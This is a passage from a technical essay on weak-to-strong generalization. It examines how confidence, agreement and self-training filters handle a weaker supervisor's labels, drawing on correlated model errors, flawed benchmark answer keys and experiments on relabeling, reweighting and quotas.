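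A filter therefore improves the labels at a given difficulty level only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones. On hard problems, this filter keeps a larger share of the wrong ones. This can happen if the supervisor has a misconception, because it answers confidently when it applies the misconception and hesitates when it notices a difficulty, even if its hesitant answer is right.

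A somewhat better filter would not be enough. For most of the retained hard labels to be correct, a filter that keeps 9 correct ones would have to let through fewer than 9 of the 70 wrong ones.

The total doesn't show this because only 5% of the retained labels are on hard problems, so a random check of 100 would include about five. In use, half of the problems are hard. If the student had the same error rate as its retained labels at each difficulty level, it would be wrong on 42% of the problems in use, compared with 41% without the filter.

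### Random and systematic errors

How much harm these labels do depends on whether their errors follow a pattern. Suppose the hard problems each have ten possible answers, and 76% of their labels are wrong. If the errors are random, each of the nine wrong answers gets about 8% of the labels, and the correct answer gets 24%. A student looking for a single method that explains the labels will find that the correct method fits best, even though most of the labels are wrong.

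Now suppose all the errors come from one misconception, such as adding fractions by adding the numerators and denominators separately, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. The wrong method fits 76% of the labels and the correct one 24%. The error rate is the same, but a model trained on these labels now learns the misconception.

Correct labels on easy problems do little to offset this. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, 1% of labels are random slips, and the supervisor's rule differs from the true rule only where the misconception applies. A label that follows the misconception is then 99 times as likely under the supervisor's rule as under the true rule. A correct label on a problem where the two rules give the same answer is equally likely under both, so even hundreds of such labels favor neither rule.

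EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, similarly describes a weak model's labels as stronger evidence for that model's rules of thumb than for the truth. A student trained on these labels can still learn the truth if pretraining already made the true rule much more plausible than the rules of thumb. Each systematic error that passes the filter reduces that advantage.

Filters that score confidence or consistency also tend to remove the less harmful errors. Suppose that of 100 labels, 80 are correct, 10 are random slips and 10 come from a misconception. A filter that compares the supervisor's answers over several attempts at each question might remove all the slips, reducing the error rate from 20% to 11%. But a student with enough data would ignore the slips even without the filter, and would learn the misconception in either case.

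### How far students copy each kind

Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in one experiment by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate exactly. The student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They also compared other patterns of error, keeping the error rate the same as a real weak model's. The errors were random, tied to prompt length, or placed on the questions where a student trained on true labels was least confident or most confidently correct. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets of labels. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

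In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy. They added text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every prompt, with the stated opinion always matching the supervisor's label. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. When they added a confidence loss, which encourages the student to make confident predictions even when these contradict the labels, the average PGR fell from about 0.8 on the original tasks to 0.046.

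Future models may find human errors almost this easy to copy. Adding random noise to the labels doesn't solve the problem. When Burns and colleagues tried it, the students copied the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

Ordinary students copy far less than this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion. These students correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the same student model got right after training on true labels. The tasks had two possible answers, so the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28%.

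That figure is an average over 15 language tasks and over all of the supervisor's errors. The errors that pass a filter are the ones the supervisor is most confident about, and they may be easier or harder to copy than the average error. None of these experiments measured that directly.

### When supervisors share mistakes

Agreement between supervisors is a poor filter when they make the same mistakes. Let e be the error rate of each of two supervisors, ρ the correlation between their errors, and s the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Then

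- both are wrong with probability e² + ρ × e × (1 − e),
- both give the same wrong answer with s times that probability, and
- both are right with probability 1 − 2e plus the probability that both are wrong.

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0. With four possible answers and all wrong answers equally likely, s is 1/3. The table shows what happens when each supervisor is wrong 30% of the time.

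| Errors | Both right | Same wrong answer | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0, s = 1/3) | 49% | 3% | 6% |
| Same wrong answer more likely (ρ = 0, s = 0.6) | 49% | 5.4% | 10% |
| Errors also on the same questions (ρ = 0.5, s = 0.6) | 59.5% | 11.7% | 16% |
| Identical (ρ = 1, s = 1) | 70% | 30% | 30% |

Keeping only the questions on which the supervisors agree reduces the error rate from 30% to 6% if their errors are independent. If their errors are identical, they agree on every question, so the filter removes nothing and the error rate stays at 30%, even though the filter's coverage looks excellent.

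Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

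Two models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Choosing supervisors from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

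Random choice is a weak baseline for how often supervisors agree on wrong answers, because exam questions often include tempting wrong answers that would attract even unrelated supervisors. But a filter that keeps labels supervisors agree on will pass a shared wrong answer whatever the reason for the agreement.

Goel and colleagues compared models with a measure called CAPA, which adjusts for how often two models would agree by chance:

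CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the models would agree if they were right independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² / 3, or 65.3% of them. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that give the same answer only slightly more probability than the others count as less similar than two that give it all the probability.

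Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and average CAPA still rose with accuracy. CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. If the trend continues, agreement between models will become weaker evidence of correctness as the models improve.

Shared mistakes also limit what a student can correct. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, students gained less from the supervisor's labels when the two models were more similar before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. They caution that this does not show that similarity caused the smaller gains, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

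Using a model to check labels has the same problem. If the checker makes the same mistake as the supervisor, it marks the wrong label as correct. When Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored higher than they should have, especially if they came from the same company as the judge. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B judge answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had known answers, scoring 51% compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B.

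### Errors in expert answer keys

Careful human checking also lets errors through. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems from the research organization Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and answers, and other experts reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random subsample still found errors in about 1 problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*).

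In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers had not yet finished checking the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing another 12.

These numbers cover the whole benchmark rather than a selection of suspicious problems. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 hardest problems (38%) and 128 of the 300 easier ones (43%), so the hardest tier did not have a higher error rate overall. But Epoch AI removed 7 of the 50 hardest problems outright and only 5 of the other 300.

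The earlier estimate of 1 in 20 also came from a random sample, so selection does not explain why it was so much lower. A more likely explanation is that the second human reviewers missed many of the errors that the first ones had missed, although the benchmark also gained problems between the two reviews. Error rates measured by fallible checkers, and the guarantees that developers calculate from checked labels, account only for the errors that the checkers notice. If a checker shares the supervisor's misconception, a sample of 59 labels can appear free of errors even when many of the labels are wrong.

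The best-known case in programming is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks in which tests determine whether a model's code change is correct. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that correct code need not have, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the task description had not mentioned.

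OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct code are probably more common among such tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the set. If all the other tasks were sound, the flaws would affect 82 of the 500, or about 16%. The audit is also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong code, because o3 would often have passed them.

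OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit that checked for both in SWE-Bench Pro, a more demanding successor. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who made the final judgment found 200 of them broken. Software engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find flaws in the other 445.

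The audits also suggest looking for confidently wrong labels where a capable model persistently disagrees with them, but someone then has to decide whether the model or the label is right. EleutherAI tested a version without this step, using a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, to supervise Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the supervisor's labels from the student's internal activations, then dropped roughly the 10% of labels with which a classifier disagreed most. Across 21 datasets, the students generally did worse than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that the classifiers had also learned the supervisor's systematic errors, in which case they would have disagreed with many correct labels instead.

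### Training on the student's own confident answers

A student that supervises itself comes close to an extreme case of correlated errors, in which supervisors share all their mistakes. Test-time reinforcement learning uses no outside source of labels. A model answers each problem many times, developers take the most common answer as the label, and training rewards the answers that match it.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time, gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and gives other answers 10% of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, the shares change as follows.

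| Answer | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 27% | 16% | 9% |
| Most common wrong answer | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Others | 10% | 7% | 4% | 2% |

A filter that requires a 75% majority would exclude this problem at the start but accept the wrong label after two rounds. The majority has grown only because training rewarded agreement. Applying the filter from the beginning would keep the model from training on this problem, but training on similar problems could still push the same wrong answer above the cutoff.

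*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. The loop is therefore most dangerous on hard problems, where developers most need the student to improve. To counter this, the paper weights the votes by the results of checks with a tool, which add evidence from outside the model.

Experiments show that a model's confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, once with true labels and once with majority votes as labels. The share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster with majority votes than with true labels, but accuracy did not improve to match.

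Longer training can make the model worse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites 2025 work by Shafayat and colleagues in which training on majority votes improved a model at first and then made its performance collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several combinations of models and subjects with two rewards, one for matching the majority of 16 answers and one for the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, every model except Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B failed in some way. When the general-purpose Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on science questions, the majority-vote reward rose sharply and performance then declined. The confidence reward led to a complete collapse.

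Even Qwen2.5-Math, which specializes in mathematics, avoided collapse only with majority votes. With the confidence reward, its training on math problems collapsed after about 200 steps. Majority voting at least requires separate attempts to reach the same answer, while a model can become more confident in each attempt even if those attempts disagree.

### Why self-training can still help

Majority voting also strengthens correct answers. If the correct answer starts at 50% and the most common wrong one at 40%, the same rounds of training raise the correct answer to 89%. A model whose majority answers are mostly right can therefore become much more accurate when it answers only once, even if its majority answers never change.

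*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the errors do less damage than the loop suggests. The researchers compared the model updates that majority votes would produce with those that true answers would produce. The differences between the two pointed in unrelated directions from problem to problem, much as they would with random rewards. The updates from true answers shared a direction, which dominated once training averaged over more than a few dozen problems, so wrong votes then act like random label noise.

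The models in these experiments also corrected some of their wrong majority answers. On problems not used in training, this happened about three times as often as it would from repeated sampling alone. Training on true answers still produced more accurate majority answers, and majority-vote training mainly made single answers more reliable.

This argument depends on the errors being unrelated across problems. A misconception that causes the same wrong step in hundreds of problems would give the errors a common direction too, and averaging would reinforce that direction. The result is consistent with the collapses if the errors are mostly unrelated early on and training stops before the model learns to maximize agreement regardless of correctness. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found the errors unrelated at every checkpoint it examined, so it does not show whether or when that changes.

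*MILES* (2026) offers a smaller piece of evidence that confidently wrong labels can be harmless. The method stores instructions for a language model and trains small components, called selection heads, to choose among them, using the model's confident answers as labels. On AIME 2025 problems with GPT-4.1 mini, using all the confident answers gave 60.3% accuracy. Removing the wrong ones lowered accuracy slightly, probably because fewer examples remained. This result may not carry over to ordinary students, because errors in choosing an instruction may matter less than errors that training builds into the model's answers.

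Developers can also combine the student's answers with an outside supervisor's labels. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used does this. In its simplest form, the student trains toward

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and α is 0.5. The student's target probability for "yes" is then 0.35 if it currently predicts "no" and 0.85 if it predicts "yes". If "yes" is wrong, a student that already predicts "no" can keep its correct answer, but the target reinforces the mistake in a student that predicts "yes".

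With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, the confidence loss raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 0.5 to nearly 0.8. In EleutherAI's tests on smaller models, it did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

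Filtering a fixed supervisor's labels avoids the loop, because training the student does not change the supervisor's confidence. The loop can return when each student labels data for the next. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a new trust function on solved puzzles at every step of their chain of chess models, so a student could not raise its labels' scores merely by becoming more confident.

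## Which problems the filter removes, and how to bring them back

A stricter cutoff leaves fewer problems and also changes what they are about, because reliability scores tend to be lower on hard problems and unfamiliar topics. For any group of problems, such as the hard ones or those about probability,

share of the retained set = share before filtering × (coverage of the group ÷ overall coverage).

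In the running example, the confidence filter keeps 74% of all problems but only 37% of the hard ones. The share of hard problems therefore falls from 10% to 5%, while the share of easy problems rises from 60% to 72%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report that their trust function favors easier problems.

Purity alone is a poor guide to the cutoff. If the score ranks labels well, lowering the cutoff adds labels that are less accurate than those already retained, so purity is highest at the strictest cutoff, even if only a handful of problems pass it. A lower cutoff is better if the added correct labels help the student more than the added wrong ones hurt it. This is most likely when the added problems are of a kind that is rare in the retained set, or when the errors in their labels are random and average out.

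### Filtering math problems at different cutoffs

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured this trade-off on two sets of math problems: GSM8K, with 7,000 grade-school training problems, and MATH, with 6,000 competition problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B. Their method has two stages. In the first stage,

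1. the supervisor writes ten step-by-step solutions to each problem;
2. the most common final answer becomes the label, and its majority share is the supervisor's confidence;
3. developers train the student on the problems for which this confidence reaches a cutoff.

In the second stage, the trained student answers the discarded problems, and developers apply the same consistency filter to its answers. They add the passing answers to the retained set, then train a fresh copy of the original student on the combined data.

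The table shows the student's percentage accuracy on test problems after the first stage. (Shi and colleagues report no result for DeepSeek on MATH at the 100% cutoff.)

| Cutoff | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.5 | 29.8 | 71.0 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
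| 60% | 80.1 | 31.4 | 70.4 | 15.8 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 33.2 | 69.1 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.2 | 22.6 | 67.6 | – |

Raising the cutoff made the labels more accurate but did not always improve the students. The Llama student gained 7 points on MATH as the cutoff rose to 70%. When it trained only on problems where all ten solutions agreed, it scored lower than it did without a filter, and slightly below its supervisor's 23.8%.

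The best cutoff was 70% in three of the four columns but 30% for DeepSeek on MATH. That supervisor solved 11.4% of the test problems, so there were probably very few training problems on which it reached the same answer nine times out of ten. A 70% cutoff in that case would have given a slightly lower result than no filtering. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that good cutoffs vary widely between tasks and that choosing one automatically is an open problem.

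They attribute the decline at high cutoffs to the problems that the filter removes. MATH rates difficulty from 1 to 5, and the average rating fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the cutoff rose. The share of counting and probability problems also fell, from 10.79% to 4.31% in the strictest set.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the number of problems fell along with their difficulty and variety. To separate these effects, the researchers could have trained a student on an equally small set with the original mix of problems.

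### Relabeling the discarded problems

The next table gives the results of both stages at the best cutoffs, with the performance gap recovered (PGR) in brackets.

| Models and test | Supervisor | No filter | First stage | Second stage | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 (0.07) | 80.3 (0.99) | 81.5 (1.21) | 80.4 |
| Llama, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 (0.36) | 34.4 (1.13) | 35.2 (1.21) | 33.2 |
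| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 (0.51) | 71.1 (0.83) | 72.9 (0.90) | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 (0.66) | 21.2 (1.20) | 21.8 (1.27) | 19.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the filter. Relabeling added between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and on MATH the gain was three or four more correct answers out of 500. These figures come from whichever of many cutoffs scored best on the test problems, so they make both filtering and relabeling look better than they would in practice.

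The full results are more mixed. Shi and colleagues tried 60 combinations of cutoffs for the two stages, and the second stage improved on the first in 40 of them. It helped in all 16 combinations for Llama on GSM8K but in only 4 of 15 for Llama on MATH, the harder dataset.

The benefit of relabeling depends on the second filter. For Llama on GSM8K, adding only the student's consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the first cutoff, while adding all of its answers never helped and lowered accuracy by up to 1.2 points. A third round, tested only with DeepSeek, added at most 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH, and four of the six cutoffs tested gave no improvement.

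The method also worked on yes-or-no versions of the SciQ questions, but the gains were small. With Qwen 1.8B as the supervisor, a 14B student scored 88.6% without a filter, 89.4% after the first stage and 89.7% after the second. It scored 93.5% with true labels.

### When a student beats the ceiling

A PGR above 1, or 100%, means the student did better than the same model trained on true labels. This happened in three of the four rows, so training on true labels did not set an upper limit on the student's performance.

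One likely reason is that a label for a math problem includes a worked solution as well as a final answer. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *DART-Math* that human-written solutions tend to be less detailed than model-written ones and less useful for training. The true-label baseline would then measure how much the student learns from terse solutions, not the most it could learn. A fairer ceiling would use model-written solutions with verified answers. Shi and colleagues found that the solutions matter a great deal. When they trained a student on only the supervisor's final answers to GSM8K problems, it scored 13.6%, slightly below its supervisor's 14.6%.

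PGR also exaggerates small differences when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. For Llama on GSM8K, the gap between them is only 5.6 points, so one point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.18. The small MATH test set adds noise. On a larger set of 5,000 test problems, DeepSeek's first-stage PGR fell from 1.20 to 0.99, and its best second-stage result fell from 1.27 to 1.11.

### Reweighting the retained problems

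Developers could also keep the retained set unchanged and correct its mix of problems with importance reweighting, as Cheng and colleagues did. In the running example, dividing each difficulty level's share of the problems in use by its share of the retained set gives the following weights.

| Difficulty | Retained problems | Share of retained set | Share in use | Weight | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
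| Easy | 536 | 72% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 168 | 23% | 30% | 1.32 | 14% |
| Hard | 37 | 5% | 50% | 10.0 | 76% |

The weighted set has the right mix, but half of its total weight rests on 37 problems. The effective sample size measures the cost of such uneven weights:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of problems when all weights are equal. Here it is 741² / (536 × 0.28² + 168 × 1.32² + 37 × 10.0²), or about 136, so an average over the 741 weighted problems is roughly as noisy as an average over 136 problems drawn from the mix in use.

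Weighting also removes the filter's apparent gain in label accuracy. It raises the share of wrong labels from 7.7% to 42%, the figure calculated earlier for the mix in use. Reweighting the 1,000 unfiltered problems in the same way gives 41% wrong labels and an effective sample size of about 349, so the filter has cut the effective amount of data by more than half without making the weighted labels more accurate.

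A filter that works better on hard problems would change this result. The top group of the confidence score described earlier contained 30 hard labels, half of them correct. With that score, the weighted error is 29%, though the effective sample size is only about 109. So reweighting can be worthwhile, but only if the filter is selective on the problems that receive large weights.

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) connects this quantity to how well a student generalizes. Dividing it by the number of examples, as the paper does, gives an effective share of 18% for the filtered set and 35% for the unfiltered set. The paper then adapts an existing bound on how far the student's loss in use can exceed its weighted training loss. The bound is proportional to 1/√(effective share), so the filter loosens it by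 about 38%, even before accounting for the smaller number of problems. The theorem assumes correct labels, so it doesn't cover the bigger difficulty here.

They also prove that describing the examples with more features never raises the limit that the sample's effective share approaches as the sample grows. If developers match topics as well as difficulty, the weights can become more uneven but not less. If they match difficulty alone, probability problems may still be missing from the hard group. The retained hard problems may also be unusual in ways that nobody recorded, such as resembling familiar exercises.

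Nor can any weight restore a kind of problem that is entirely absent, so a filter that keeps only easy problems needs another remedy.

### What the other remedies assume

To teach the student about the missing problems, developers need more information about their answers. Each remedy gets it from a different place.

| Remedy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Relabel discarded problems with the first student | The student is often right where the supervisor was unsure, and its confidence shows when |
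| Buy correct labels for some of the problems | A better source than the supervisor can solve them |
| Give the supervisor assistance | The help corrects more mistakes than it introduces |
| Set quotas by difficulty or topic | The filter can find enough correct labels in every group |
| Give doubtful labels less weight instead of dropping them | These labels are right often enough to be informative |

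### Letting the student decide what it knows

Relabeling by consistency can miss mistakes that the student has learned from the supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a different signal. They train the student to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, using questions with known answers from another dataset. Where the predicted probability is above 80%, they replace the supervisor's label with the student's own answer. Elsewhere they keep the supervisor's label but move it slightly toward the labels of similar questions:

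new label = 0.9 × supervisor's label + 0.1 × weighted average label of similar questions.

No question is dropped, so the mix of problems stays the same. With Qwen 14B as student and Qwen 1.8B as supervisor, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.6% on SciQ, from 80.9% to 83.4% on the reading test BoolQ, and from 81.4% to 83.9% on CosmosQA, which combines reading with common sense. With the much weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, the gains were 2.8 to 5.4 points.

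The prediction transferred well between tasks. On BoolQ, accuracy stayed between 83.0% and 83.4% whether the student learned to judge itself on science questions, everyday reasoning or CosmosQA.

However, the student's confidence tends to be low on harder problems, and the labels for those problems remain 90% the supervisor's. The method therefore mainly changes labels on problems that are easy for the student. It helps when those problems are hard for the supervisor, but does little for problems that are hard for both.

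### Buying correct labels

Cheng and colleagues restored the missing region by having experts label a random sample of the problems that their rule left out. The running example shows how much the result depends on which problems developers pay experts to label. The table covers the case where developers reweight the resulting set to match the mix of problems in use.

| Correct labels bought | Number | Weighted share of wrong labels | Effective sample size |
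|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42% | 136 |
| Random sample of discarded problems | 100 | 26% | 218 |
| All discarded hard problems | 63 | 18% | 322 |
| All retained hard problems | 37 | 4% | 136 |

Correcting the 37 hard labels that passed the filter costs the least and removes the most errors, because 28 of them are wrong and each has a weight of 10. Labeling discarded problems adds more variety but leaves those 28 errors in place. A developer who can afford 100 hard labels could do both.

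Once developers have enough correct labels, adding the supervisor's labels can make a model worse. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) trained image classifiers on a few expert labels plus many labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. The BiomedCLIP labels helped only while expert labels were scarce, and began to hurt at about 100 expert labels for tissue samples, between 20 and 50 for skin images, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays.

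These turning points varied even more between diagnoses. On the X-rays, they ranged from 50 expert labels to more than 5,000, and were higher for diagnoses that BiomedCLIP recognized better. If difficulty levels behave the same way, a few correct labels could be enough to replace the supervisor on hard problems, while its labels on easy problems would remain useful until many more correct labels were available.

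Xu, James and Ryu propose training a student on the expert labels alone, comparing it with the supervisor on 10 to 50 held-out expert labels, and adding the supervisor's labels only if the student does worse. In 39 of 42 cases, this test correctly predicted whether adding those labels would help.

### Assisting the supervisor

Assistance may make the supervisor reliable on more problems, so that the filter removes fewer. Radhakrishnan proposes combining assistance with filtering by showing human raters a model's critiques, then selecting problems based on the raters' confidence.

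*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested assistance for human raters on problems where a confidence filter had rejected an AI's labels. The AI rater searched the web and judged 50 times whether a sentence written by Gemini was accurate. Its label was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of judgments that agreed with that verdict. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences with a confidence of at most 62%, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while online workers without assistance were right 69.3% of the time.

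Showing the workers the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. No other form of assistance produced a significant gain. When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but worse than unassisted workers where it was wrong. This is especially dangerous for filtering, because workers who follow the same wrong verdict will agree with one another.

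Even with the best assistance, more than a quarter of the individual labels were wrong, so developers would still need to filter or combine them. In a later round, Jain and colleagues collected about six assisted ratings per sentence. The majority was right 84.5% of the time on these sentences, compared with 71.3% for the majority of unassisted ratings in the first round. But workers from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the difference may come from practice.

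Practice later removed the benefit. Unassisted workers' accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing workers evidence no longer helped significantly on the difficult ones. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate.

Adding a second supervisor with different strengths can also raise coverage. Candès and colleagues trained a model to send each news article to either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whichever was likely to label its political bias more reliably. With errors limited to 5% of the whole dataset, GPT-4o alone could label 14% of the articles and Claude alone 8%, but together they could label 42%. Because the limit applies to the whole dataset, up to 12% of those machine labels could still be wrong. Training the model that assigns the articles also requires some expert labels.

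### Quotas by difficulty

Quotas keep easy problems from crowding out hard ones. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that learns from its own correct solutions to visual math problems. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the retained solutions and the hardest almost none. The imbalance grew as the model repeated the process.

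They tried four ways of correcting it. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2-VL 7B on three tests after five rounds, with eight attempts per problem in each round.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 |
| Keep all correct solutions | 41.0 |
| Keep at most four solutions per problem | 41.8 |
| Repeat solutions until every solved problem appears equally often | 42.8 |
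| Make more attempts at problems with more failures | 42.5 |
| Make new attempts from partway through correct solutions | 42.3 |

All four methods helped, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Simple repetition did best here, even though it adds no new solutions.

*DAST* (2025) also samples more answers to harder questions, and Tong and colleagues had earlier applied quotas to text problems. They found that one widely used set of model-written solutions to MATH had no correct new solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems. They tried two quotas, sampling until each problem had either 40 correct solutions or a number that rose with its difficulty, and they capped the number of attempts. Both approaches beat ordinary filtering on average over six math tests. With more than 100 attempts per problem, their 7B model found at least one correct answer to over 90% of a sample of MATH problems.

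These experiments used true answers to recognize correct solutions, so the extra attempts brought in hard problems without adding wrong final answers. Without an answer key, one correct solution among 100 looks like any other minority answer, and more attempts only give a more precise estimate of how often the majority answer appears.

In the running example, the filter retains 37 hard problems, so an equal quota at each difficulty level could be at most 37. That would leave 111 problems, and about 30% of them would have wrong labels, up from 7.7% before the quota. A higher quota would require lowering the cutoff to bring back discarded hard problems, 67% of which have wrong labels.

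### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Dropping a label treats it as worthless, but a doubtful label still carries some information if its errors are random. Xu, James and Ryu estimate how much. For a yes-or-no problem with equally common answers and an error rate of e, one label is worth

1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

correct labels. This gives 0.53 for an error rate of 10%, 0.28 for 20% and 0.12 for 30%. The filter in the running example discards 132 medium labels, 27% of them wrong. If those errors were random, the labels would together be worth about 20 correct ones.

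If the errors are systematic, the formula overstates the value of the labels. It also gives a positive value to labels that are worse than chance, such as those with an error rate of 67%, but only because a developer who knew the rate could reverse them. Training on the discarded hard labels without reversing them would push the student toward the wrong answers, even at a low weight. Xu, James and Ryu found such a case in the chest X-rays, where BiomedCLIP's scores for "no finding" tended to be higher for patients who did have a finding (AUC 0.28).

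With 1,000 expert labels for skin images, two training methods designed for noisy labels raised AUC by 0.11 to 0.13 over ordinary training on the combined labels. One of them, generalized cross-entropy, gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns low probability. But neither method changed the number of expert labels at which BiomedCLIP's labels began to hurt performance.

Evidence from language tasks is also mixed, as Guo and Yang's comparison of weighting and filtering showed. Lang, Huang and Li tested several loss functions that reduce the supervisor's influence without dropping any problems, including the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, that loss raised accuracy by 4.3 points on SciQ but lowered it by 3.7 on BoolQ. The reverse KL loss, which others had proposed to make students more tolerant of wrong labels, raised accuracy by 0.4 to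 2.1 points in all six combinations of supervisor and dataset.

Another method replaced labels with the student's own answers where the student was likely to be right. It beat all of these losses in all six combinations, though sometimes by less than a tenth of a point. Unlike the losses, it also used true answers from another dataset.

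## What the student does on problems unlike those retained

Suppose a filter keeps the 590 correct labels on the easy problems in the running example and drops the 10 wrong ones, along with all the harder problems. One student learns to give the true answer, and another learns to give the answer the supervisor would give. Both match all 590 labels, so they have the same training loss. In use, the first student is always right, while the second is right about 59% of the time, like the supervisor.

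The retained labels cannot distinguish between these students, because a correct label is equally likely under both rules where they agree. In the earlier example with 1% random slips, a label that followed a misconception was 99 times as likely under the supervisor's rule as under the true rule. If pretraining had made the true rule a million times as plausible as the supervisor's, three such labels would make the two about equally plausible, since 99³ is 970,299.

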